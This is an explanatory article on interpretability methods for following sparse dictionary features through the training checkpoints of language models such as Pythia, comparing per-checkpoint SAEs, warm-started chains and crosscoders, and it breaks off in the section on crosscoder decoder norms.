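# Tracking sparse dictionary features across the training checkpoints of a language model

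## Features, checkpoints and what it means for a feature to persist

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model's weights change over many thousands of small updates. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Researchers can use these to study how a model's internals develop as well as how its predictions improve. One method is to break the model's internal activity into many simple components called features, each active on a recognisable kind of text, and follow them from one checkpoint to the next.

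In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked features across training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One feature, number 10523, is active on plural nouns for human beings, such as "people", "students" and "bloggers". Such a feature can help the model choose between "is" and "are", and they estimated how much it contributed to such choices at three checkpoints. Of its total effect over the three, 2 percent came at the first checkpoint (after about one billion tokens of training text), 68 percent at the second (four billion) and 30 percent at the last (nearly 300 billion).

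The model may already have represented plural nouns for people at one billion tokens without using that representation to choose a verb, and it may represent them quite differently at the end of training than it did at four billion. The feature also depends on the fitting procedure, which might have divided the same activity differently on another run. We therefore cannot conclude that the feature formed between one and four billion tokens and then persisted in a weaker form.

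### From activations to features

Pythia is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It keeps a vector for each input token, which starts as a fixed embedding of that token. Every layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, or readout, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Below, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer.

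The entries of such vectors rarely mean anything on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This can work if only a few features are active at once.

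A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that exploits this sparsity. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for each of $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than the number of entries in $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so feature $i$ stays silent unless $x$ lies far enough along the encoder vector $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

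$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds when it fires. The full set of features makes up the dictionary. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for activity, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The formula assumes that every $d_i$ has length one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction.

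The L1 penalty has a side effect. Take an activation that consists of one feature at strength 3. The SAE minimises $(3 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum lies at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$, a little below the true value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero:

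$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are the encoder vectors. Training needs no sparsity penalty because the researcher sets the number of active features, $k$, directly. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trained a separate SAE of this kind at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Each SAE has 32,768 features and $k = 32$, so about one feature in a thousand is active on any token.

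The number of features found in a model depends partly on settings such as dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features to the same layer of 512 neurons. They took no position on whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, although they leaned towards the first view because they found similar features in different models.

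### Checkpoint suites and their clocks

Most work on feature development uses Pythia, a suite of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research on training. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within a version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the published tools reconstruct the exact batch used for every update.

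Each Pythia model was trained for 143,000 steps and has 154 public checkpoints. They were saved at step 0, before any learning, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 onwards. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so multiplying the number of steps by 2.1 million gives the approximate number of tokens. Some researchers count in steps and others in tokens, percentages of training or checkpoint numbers, so a table is useful for converting between them.

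| Checkpoint number (from 0) | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 0.13 billion | 0.04% |
| 10 | 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 11 | 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 12 | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Bayazit and colleagues label their Pythia checkpoints 128M, 1B, 4B and 286B tokens. These labels fit steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 at a rounded two million tokens per step, so "286B" is the same final model that others place at 300 billion tokens. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, report that most features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B begin to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, which falls between Bayazit and colleagues' second and third checkpoints.

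The factor of 2.1 million tokens per step applies only to Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models that were trained on half a million tokens per step, so step 1,000 means 0.5 billion tokens. Each of these models has 609 checkpoints, according to a survey of public suites by Xu, Huang and colleagues in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). The survey lists about 1,450 checkpoints for the first OLMo models, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only 21 for the much larger BLOOM, at 176 billion. Xu and colleagues found no public intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. The evidence on feature development therefore comes from fairly small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters in Xu and colleagues' study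 and 6.9 billion in Ge and colleagues'.

### Three senses of persistence

Suppose a dictionary for the finished model contains a feature for plural nouns, and a dictionary for an earlier checkpoint contains a candidate for the same feature. Calling them the same could mean that they have the same firing pattern (their activations over a fixed set of tokens), the same decoder direction, or the same effect on the model's predictions when they fire.

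A toy model with two-dimensional activations shows how these can differ. Suppose the readout acts on the feature with no layers in between, and let $u$ be the readout vector for "are" minus the readout vector for "is". Each unit of activation then pushes the prediction towards "are" by $d \cdot u$. The table compares an early checkpoint with three possible later ones.

| Checkpoint | Firing on "keys", "students", "cabinet" | Direction $d$ | Readout difference $u$ | Push towards "are" per unit |
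|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3, 2, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Later, case A | 3, 2, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Later, case B | 3, 2, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Later, case C | 0, 0, 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

In case A, the feature activates on the same words and has the same effect, but its direction has rotated by 90 degrees and the readout has rotated with it. In case B, only the readout has rotated, so the feature still marks plural nouns along the old direction but no longer helps to choose the verb. In case C, the direction and the effect per unit of activation are unchanged, but the feature now activates on a singular noun, where a push towards "are" is a mistake.

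Something close to case A seems to be common. Ge and colleagues found that most features' decoder directions before step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal to their directions afterward. They used a crosscoder, a single dictionary for many checkpoints that gives each feature one shared activation, so the firing pattern is constant by construction and only the change in direction is a finding. Xu and colleagues trained one SAE per checkpoint and found that directions kept drifting after the kind of text each feature fires on had settled. A researcher who searches an early checkpoint for a direction from the finished model could therefore miss a feature that was active on all the expected words.

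Pythia-1B provides an example of case B. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 and kept the last-layer vector $h$, which they call the hidden state. "Is" scored higher than "are" under that checkpoint's readout, but when they applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same vector, "are" scored higher. The score of token $v$ is $h \cdot w_v$, where $w_v$ is the row of the readout for that token, so the score can change between two checkpoints because the hidden state changes, the row changes, or both do.

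He and colleagues held $h$ fixed, so the score changed only through the row, by $h \cdot (w_v^{\mathrm{final}} - w_v^{\mathrm{early}})$, and the whole reversal came from the readout. They therefore distinguish available information, which a simple linear classifier can recover from the hidden state, from information that the model natively expresses in its own predictions. Their example uses a complete hidden state, but a single feature's direct contribution to the score, $f\,(d \cdot w_v)$, depends on the readout in the same way. For a feature in a middle layer, the later layers can change as well.

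Case C has no equally clear counterpart. Xu and colleagues describe "shifting" features, which keep their place in a series of dictionaries while their main association moves to a different token or to a broader concept. But most directions drifted over the same period, so the directions of these features probably changed too.

To measure a feature's effect on the output, researchers intervene on the model or estimate what an intervention would do. Bayazit and colleagues define a feature's indirect effect by setting its activation to zero and recording how far the log-probability of the wrong word rises relative to that of the right one. They approximate this with gradients, and the shares for feature 10523 come from such estimates. Another of their features, for the singular noun "woman", had 55 percent of its effect at one billion tokens, 10 percent at four billion and 34 percent at the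 end. Whether this feature persisted depends on the definition, because a crosscoder gives it one firing pattern throughout, while its contribution to verb agreement fell sharply and then partly recovered.

### Two trained objects, two kinds of seed

All of this assumes that the dictionaries accurately reflect the model, and that assumption is weak. An SAE starts from random weights and its loss has many local optima, so separate training runs can learn different features. Even the numbering of the features is arbitrary, because shuffling them does not change the SAE's reconstruction as long as each encoder vector stays with its decoder direction. Feature 9 in one dictionary therefore has no particular relation to feature 9 in an independently trained one. Pairing up the most similar features does not remove the problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same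 Data Learn Different Features*, found only 42 percent of features in common between two SAEs for the same layer of the same Pythia-160M model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, list this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs.

Dictionaries trained on two checkpoints can differ for reasons other than a change in the model. For example, the final dictionary might have a feature for plural nouns denoting people, while the dictionary for step 10,000 has nothing like it. The model may not have learned the category by then, or the earlier dictionary may have covered the same tokens with separate features for "people" and "students", or with one broad feature for all plurals. Training a second dictionary on the step-10,000 model from a different random start offers a partial check.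 If the second dictionary has the feature, the first one missed it. If it doesn't, the feature is more likely to be absent from the model, though both dictionaries may have missed it.

Xu and colleagues give each SAE a warm start from the weights of the previous one, which keeps the numbering of features stable and reduces the compute needed for training. The crosscoder provides similar continuity by sharing feature activations across checkpoints. Both methods reduce accidental differences between dictionaries, but they might also make a feature look more continuous than the model's own representation is. Xu and colleagues report control experiments in which the warm start alone did not explain why their features converged.

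Comparisons between dictionaries can involve two kinds of random seed. The dictionary seed sets the random start of the dictionary's training. When only this seed varies and the language model is held fixed, any disagreement between dictionaries is measurement noise. The model seed sets the random start of the language model's own training, and sometimes also the order of its data. Varying it tests whether a feature that lasted through one training run would arise in another. The GPT-2 models mentioned above come in two sizes with five seeds each, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* also lists ten seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia. The eight original Pythia sizes can't be used to compare model seeds, because they differ in architecture and share one order of data. Since every model needs a dictionary fitted to its activations,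 a comparison across model seeds also contains dictionary noise. A low overlap between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two dictionaries for a single model would overlap.

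## Choosing checkpoints and training a dictionary for each

Researchers who want to follow features through pretraining first have to choose which checkpoints to study. A Pythia model has 154, and training a dictionary for each one at even a few layers would take hundreds of runs. The spacing between the chosen checkpoints also limits how precisely a study can date a feature, because a feature that first appears at one checkpoint could have formed at any time since the previous one studied.

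Most studies sample early training densely and late training thinly, since a model changes fastest at the start. Suppose the rate of change at step $s$ is $c/s$ for some constant $c$. The change between step $t$ and step $2t$ is then

$$\int_t^{2t} \frac{c}{s}\, ds = c \ln 2,$$

which does not depend on $t$. Under this assumption, checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on divide training into stretches with equal amounts of change. Real training follows no such exact law, but the logic explains why Pythia's published steps double up to 512.

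He and colleagues used 32 Pythia checkpoints and chose them before fitting any dictionary, so their results could not influence the choice. Xu and colleagues used every public checkpoint up to step 22,000, then every fifth one, plus the final model. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used only seven checkpoints, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. The table shows how these schedules divide the same training run.

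| Study | Before step 1,000 | Steps 1,000 to 10,000 | After step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public Pythia checkpoints | 11 | 10 | 133 |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| He and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Stecher and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing between step 0 and step 1,000, Stecher and colleagues can count the features that appeared in that interval but cannot order them.

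Other model suites often have too few early checkpoints to offer a choice. He et al. rejected Olmo 3 because its first training stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and TinyLlama because its first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens. SmolLM3 has one checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. If its features form as early as Pythia's, most would already exist by the first checkpoint.

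### Letting the model's behaviour pick the checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around the points in training where the model seemed to change, based on visible shifts in two quantities. One was accuracy on subject-verb agreement in BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ in a single grammatical point. The other was the cosine similarity between middle-layer activations at every pair of checkpoints, averaged over the task's sentences.

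In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from chance (about 50 percent) to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable until the end of training. A smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned some cases, such as irregular plural subjects, before harder ones with a distracting clause between subject and verb. The checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens were therefore chosen, along with the final model.

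OLMo-1B changed in more stages, and they chose checkpoints at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing. For BLOOM-1B, they used MultiBLiMP, a multilingual counterpart of BLiMP, and chose checkpoints at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens.

This method uses limited compute on the part of training where a change is known to happen, but it makes the result depend on one task. Nearly 99 percent of Pythia's training falls between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and features for programming languages or legal text could form anywhere in that range. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect their conclusions.

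Both signals can also be misleading. Accuracy depends on the readout as well as on the hidden state, so it may rise some time after the relevant features have formed. Similarity between raw activations falls when a representation rotates, even if it still encodes the same information.

The range of checkpoints can greatly affect the results. In a control, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of Pythia-1B. When the schedule started at step 0, 24.1 percent of its features were strong early in training and clearly weaker at the end, compared with 0.02 percent for 32 checkpoints starting at step 256.

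When He and colleagues cut the first dictionary's curves at step 256, 25.4 percent of its features still had the early-decaying shape, so the difference can't be explained by these features having already faded by that step. The two dictionaries therefore described the same stretch of the same model's training differently because one had also been fitted to the first few checkpoints. Dictionaries trained separately avoid this problem, since each is fitted to only one checkpoint.

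### Applying the final dictionary backward

The way to trace a feature back through training that takes the least compute is to train one dictionary on the finished model and run the activations of earlier checkpoints through it. Each feature then keeps the same index at every checkpoint. This method assumes that any feature present earlier had roughly the same direction as it does at the end.

That assumption fails in case A of the toy model, where the direction for plural nouns rotated from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. A dictionary for the later model has an encoder vector close to $(0, 1)$. Its dot product with the early activation for "keys", $3 \cdot (1, 0)$, is about zero, so the feature does not activate. Applying a dictionary backward therefore tends to date features too late. It also misses any feature that the model dropped before the end of training.

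Changes in scale can cause the opposite error. Stecher and colleagues found that the mean length of the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-160M was 30.8 at step 10,000 but 13.6 at the end of training. Suppose a feature in the final dictionary fires when the dot product of its encoder vector with the activation exceeds 2. A token with a dot product of 1 in the final model would have one of about 2.3 at step 10,000 if its activation pointed the same way, so the feature would fire on that token at step 10,000 but not in the final model. Rescaling the early activations to the final mean length would correct this, but not the effect of rotation.

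He and colleagues tested the backward design on the readout of Pythia-160M by training an SAE on the token rows of the final checkpoint and using it to reconstruct the rows of earlier ones. With 8,192 features, the SAE explained 79 percent of the variance in the final rows, but it failed on early checkpoints. This result concerns weights, and an SAE for activations might fail at a different point in training. A similar failure is likely, however, because Xu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues report that decoder directions rotate.

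Poor reconstruction shows that the final dictionary does not suit the early model, but it does not show which of the dictionary's features the early model lacks. If a feature fires on the expected tokens at an early checkpoint, and on few others, the early model probably had a similar feature in a similar direction, but a feature that does not fire may have been either absent or represented in a different direction.

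### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Training a new dictionary from a random start at every checkpoint avoids assuming that features keep the same directions across checkpoints. Each dictionary can fit its own model as well as its budget allows. This approach requires a full training run for each checkpoint and layer, followed by a search for matching features across dictionaries, because the features in each are numbered arbitrarily.

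Paulo and Belrose found only 42 percent overlap between two SAEs for the same model. The design assumes that a feature present in two models will appear in both of their dictionaries, so any feature that one dictionary misses looks like a birth or a death. The design therefore exaggerates turnover, and the error grows with the number of comparisons. If each comparison had an independent one-in-two chance of losing a feature that was still in the model, only one such feature in 32 would survive five comparisons. In practice the losses are probably not independent, because dictionaries recover some features far more reliably than others. The lineages that survive will then overrepresent features that are easy to find, whether or not those features lasted longest in the model.

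He and colleagues also trained 32 separate SAEs on the readout of Pythia-160M, one per checkpoint. The table compares these SAEs with the joint dictionary of the same width.

| | 32 separate SAEs | One joint dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 8,192 in each | 8,192 |
| Variance explained | 73 to 82% | 78% |
| Active features per row | 925 to 1,150 | about 204 |
| Parameters | 32 × 12.6 million | 403 million |

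The separate SAEs used about five times as many active features as the joint dictionary for a similar fit, with the same total number of parameters. Part of this gap may come from shorter training, because He and colleagues trained the separate SAEs for 100 passes over the vocabulary and the joint dictionary for 300. They also did not compare the two at equal sparsity. In a TopK dictionary, which fixes the number of active features, such a gap would appear as a larger reconstruction error instead.

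In their life-history study, Stecher and colleagues trained independent TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints and four layers each, or 28 dictionaries per model. They used $k = 32$ and 64 features per activation dimension, which gives 49,152 features per dictionary for the smaller model and 65,536 for the larger. They linked features into lineages by matching firing patterns between neighbouring checkpoints, and called a lineage a persistent carrier if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

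The training budget was tiny for dictionaries of this size. Each training run had 4,000 steps with 64 activations per step, or 256,000 activations in all, although an appendix puts the standard budget at 128,000. Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens for dictionaries with 16,384 features, and Xu and colleagues used 300 million for the first SAE of their series. With 32 active features per token, 256,000 tokens give each of 49,152 features an average of

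$$\frac{256{,}000 \times 32}{49{,}152} \approx 167$$

activations over the whole of training. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear about 26 times. This may be enough to learn common patterns, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for rare ones.

Some of the study's measurements suggest that the dictionaries fit the activations only loosely. One is loss recovery, which is based on the model's loss when a layer's activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than the activations' average scores 0. Layer 23 of Pythia-410M, which Stecher and colleagues use as a healthy comparison case, scored 0.33 at the end of training.

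The controls included repeating the procedure from other random starts, three more for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and trying a larger training budget. Across the random starts, the number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent. This stability supports the overall picture, but different starts could each produce about 50 carriers without producing the same ones.

A separate limitation is the rule for which features count. Stecher and colleagues treat a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5 percent of a fixed sample of 20,000 tokens, or 100 tokens. In a dictionary of 49,152 features with 32 active at a time, the average feature fires on $32/49{,}152$, or 0.065 percent, of tokens, so a feature must fire almost eight times as often as the average to be counted. The firing rates of all features in a dictionary add up to 32, so at most $32/0.005 = 6{,}400$ of them could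 pass. At the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, only 2,408 of the 196,608 features in the four dictionaries were live.

The rule affects what "birth" and "death" mean in the study. A feature that fires on 0.4 percent of tokens at one checkpoint and 0.6 percent at the next would count as born, even though it existed at both. The number of live features also doesn't show what the model has learned, because the untrained Pythia-160M had 3,327 of them, more than the finished model. The carriers are best understood as features that fire often and that small dictionaries recover repeatedly. The study provides very little information about narrow features, such as one for a single technical term, which make up most of a large dictionary.

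### Warm-started chains

Xu and colleagues call their warm-started series SAE-Track. For Pythia-410M, they worked with the residual stream just before layer 4 and proceeded as follows.

1. They trained an SAE from random weights on the activations of the untrained model at step 0, using 300 million tokens.
2. They copied all of its weights into a new SAE and continued training on the activations at step 1, using 5 million tokens.
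3. They did the same at steps 2, 4 and 8, starting each time from the SAE they had just finished.
4. From step 16 onward they used 15 million tokens per checkpoint.
5. They took unit number $i$ in each SAE of the series as the same feature and followed its top activating examples and its decoder direction.

For 58 checkpoints, this approach takes about 1.1 billion tokens. Training 58 SAEs from scratch at 300 million tokens each would take 17.4 billion, roughly sixteen times as many. Fixed numbering also removes the need to match features across checkpoints, although a unit's meaning may still change.

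To check the result, Xu and colleagues compared the last SAE of the chain with an ordinary SAE they trained on the final checkpoint. The two had similar total loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active features. But these metrics describe the dictionary as a whole, and two dictionaries can match on all of them while containing different features.

The justification for the chain is that activations change only a little from one step to the next, and Xu and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let $\theta$ be the weights below a given layer and $x$ the activation there for a fixed token in a fixed context. Assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is never longer than $G$, and that changing $\theta$ by a distance $\delta$ moves $x$ by at most $L\delta$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

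$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \le L \,\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert \le \eta L G.$$

If $\eta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/(LG)$, the activation moves by less than $\varepsilon$.

The bound holds for one update, but only the first two gaps in the Pythia schedule, from step 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, are that short. From step 1,000 onward, neighbouring public checkpoints lie 1,000 steps apart, and after step 22,000 the SAEs in the chain are mostly 5,000 steps apart. By the triangle inequality, the bound for $N$ steps is $N$ times as large:

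$$\lVert x_{t+N} - x_t \rVert \le N \eta L G.$$

If an activation has length 20 and moves by at most 0.01 per step, it can move at most 10 over 1,000 steps, which is half its length. Over 5,000 steps the bound is 50, enough for it to reach any other vector of length 20, including the one pointing the opposite way. Actual movement will be smaller if successive steps partly cancel. If 1,000 steps of 0.01 went in independent random directions, the typical distance would be about $0.01\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$. The theorem does not determine whether actual movement over 1,000 steps is closer to 10 or to 0.3, so that has to be measured.

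The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers normally train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight. Xu and colleagues do not estimate $L$ or $G$, so the value of $\varepsilon$ for a real model is unknown. They present the theorem as an idealised motivation and acknowledge that real checkpoints do not form such a continuous sequence of steps.

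Two SAEs can disagree even when the activations are identical, so a tight bound on how much the activations change would not settle whether the features are continuous. In SAE-Track, the dictionary stays stable because each SAE inherits the previous one's weights and so starts training close to the previous solution. The method therefore tends to exaggerate continuity, while training dictionaries independently tends to exaggerate turnover.

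An inherited feature may survive because 15 million tokens were too few to replace it. A pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears only about 150 times in such a run. Training may also reassign a unit from a feature that the model has dropped to an unrelated new one. The unit's history then looks like one feature changing its meaning, although no such change occurred in the model. Xu and colleagues warn that strict tracking of early features is impractical, partly because early features can merge and partly because SAE training selects from many possible features.

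As their main control, Xu and colleagues ran the chain in reverse, training an SAE on the final checkpoint and adapting it backward through the earlier ones. They were concerned that early SAEs would fill the dictionary with simple features and leave no room for complex ones that form later. The overall course of feature formation and the gradual alignment of decoder directions looked much the same as in the forward chain, so the order of training did not produce these trends by itself.

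That answers the worry about capacity, but both chains use warm starts, and a bias towards continuity in both directions would make them agree. Suppose a feature of the final model does not exist at step 1,000. If its unit in the reverse chain never fires on the early activations, ReLU blocks the gradient to its encoder vector, and the gradient for its decoder direction is also zero because it is proportional to the unit's activation. The unit would keep the direction it had at the last checkpoint where it fired. Xu and colleagues leave out units that never or rarely fire, which removes the clearest cases, but a unit that fires occasionally would also change slowly.

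One of their measures of feature formation avoids this problem because it uses only the final SAE, and only to select the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly in the final model. It then computes how similar those tokens' activations are at each earlier checkpoint. A rise in the forward chain's curve therefore can't be an effect of adapting SAEs between checkpoints. For the same reason, the measure's agreement between the two chains provides little evidence about warm starts.

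A more direct test would be to train new SAEs from random weights at a few checkpoints in the middle of the chain and compare them feature by feature with the inherited SAEs. Repeating the chain of SAE training on a fixed model would show how much the features change from continued SAE training alone.

### When the activations collapse

All three designs assume that the activations at each checkpoint have enough structure for a dictionary to describe. Two cases show what happens when the activations lack that structure.

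Stecher and colleagues found no persistent carriers at layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the model's last layer. The number of live features there fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. They also measured the activations without an SAE, using effective rank among other measures. Effective rank is the number of directions over which the variance is spread. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the variance, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, so variance spread evenly over 13 directions gives an effective rank of 13.

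| Step | Live features | Mean length of activations | Largest single entry | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 578 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 |

The other three layers examined in this model showed no such break, and the model's loss on held-out text kept falling throughout. A count of births and deaths would show nearly 600 features dying at once while the model was still improving. The break also inflates the study's total of late deaths for Pythia-160M.

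The direct measurements clearly show that the layer changed, but it is less clear that no dictionary could follow the change. Stecher and colleagues retrained the final SAE with 1.28 million tokens, ten times their stated standard budget, and the number of live features rose only from 37 to 38. They conclude that the collapse is intrinsic to the layer. But the extra training improved the reconstruction, raising loss recovery from −0.33, which is worse than using the average activation, to about 0.01. The larger budget was also less than half a percent of the tokens Xu and colleagues used for their first SAE.

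Low rank alone does not explain the failure. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M ended with an effective rank of 6, yet its SAE reached a loss recovery of 0.58. Stecher and colleagues attribute the difference to two further changes in the smaller model: the very large entries disappeared, and the remaining variance rotated towards directions that the readout uses.

The second case comes from Xu and colleagues. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model from the Stanford suite, the activations of randomly chosen tokens became nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity close to 1. If all activations have the same length and a pairwise similarity of 0.99, their mean accounts for about 99 percent of their squared length. A dictionary can then reconstruct them fairly well with its constant term $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and using features to describe the remaining 1 percent may increase the sparsity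 penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error.

Near this point, SAE-Track became unstable and its features shifted abruptly. In a warm-started chain, the damage persists after the activations recover because every later SAE inherits weights from the disrupted ones. Unit 500 after the collapse may therefore not correspond to unit 500 before it. If each dictionary is trained independently, the collapse damages only the dictionaries for the affected checkpoints, but it still breaks any lineage that passes through them. Xu and colleagues saw a severe collapse in only one of the five models they tested, and recommend analysing only the checkpoints that follow it.

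Simple statistics would reveal both problems before training a dictionary. Stecher and colleagues needed only 3,000 tokens per checkpoint to measure the lengths and largest entries, and 4,000 to measure the effective rank. Computing the average similarity between random tokens takes just as little computation.

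## Training one dictionary on several checkpoints at once

A crosscoder is trained on all the chosen checkpoints at once, so it doesn't require matching features between separate dictionaries or starting each dictionary from the weights of the previous one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, to study features that extend over several layers of a model and to compare models. Checkpoints from one training run can take the place of the layers or models.

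### From several activations to one

Every chosen checkpoint first processes the same text, which gives one activation $x^{(c)}$ per token for each checkpoint $c$, all from the same layer. The crosscoder has a separate encoder vector $w_i^{(c)}$ for each feature $i$ at each checkpoint. It takes the dot product of each encoder vector with the activation from the same checkpoint, adds up the results and applies ReLU to the sum:

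$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} w_i^{(c)} \cdot x^{(c)} + b_i\Big)$$

All checkpoints share this one value $f_i$. Each has its own decoder directions $d_i^{(c)}$, from which the crosscoder rebuilds that checkpoint's activation:

$$\hat{x}^{(c)} = b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(c)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(c)}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all checkpoints together, plus a sparsity penalty:

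$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \lVert x^{(c)} - \hat{x}^{(c)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{c} \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i^{(c)} \rVert$$

The lengths of a feature's decoder directions, called decoder norms, can differ between checkpoints, so the penalty multiplies the feature's activation by the decoder norm at each checkpoint. If a feature helps reconstruct the activations of only one checkpoint, its decoder norms at the others add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks them.

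Suppose the encoder terms of a plural-noun feature for the token "students" are 0.2 at an early checkpoint, 1.5 at a middle one and 2.3 at a late one, and the bias is −1. The shared activation is $0.2 + 1.5 + 2.3 - 1 = 3$. With decoder norms of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the feature adds vectors of length 0.3, 1.8 and 2.7 to the three reconstructions, and its penalty is $3 \times (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9)\,\lambda = 4.8\,\lambda$. The feature contributes to the early reconstruction even though the early encoder term alone is too small to offset the bias.

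Ge and colleagues added a gate that lets a feature be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others. The gate compares the length of the contribution, $f_i \lVert d_i^{(c)} \rVert$, with a learned threshold and sets the contribution to zero if the length is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the feature above would be inactive on "students" at the early checkpoint and active at the other two. On a token with a shared value of 1.5, the contributions would be 0.15, 0.9 and 1.35, so the feature would be active only at the late checkpoint.

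The set of tokens that activate a feature can therefore grow or shrink over training, but any token that activates the feature at a checkpoint where its norm is small also activates it at checkpoints where its norm is larger. A crosscoder would need two features to represent case C of the toy model, where a feature moved from "keys" and "students" to "cabinet".

### Reading strength from the decoder norms

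Because training shortens a feature's direction wherever it does not help, researchers read the decoder norm at a checkpoint as the feature's strength there. For two checkpoints, Lindsey and colleagues proposed the relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{(2)} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{(1)} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{(2)} \rVert}$$

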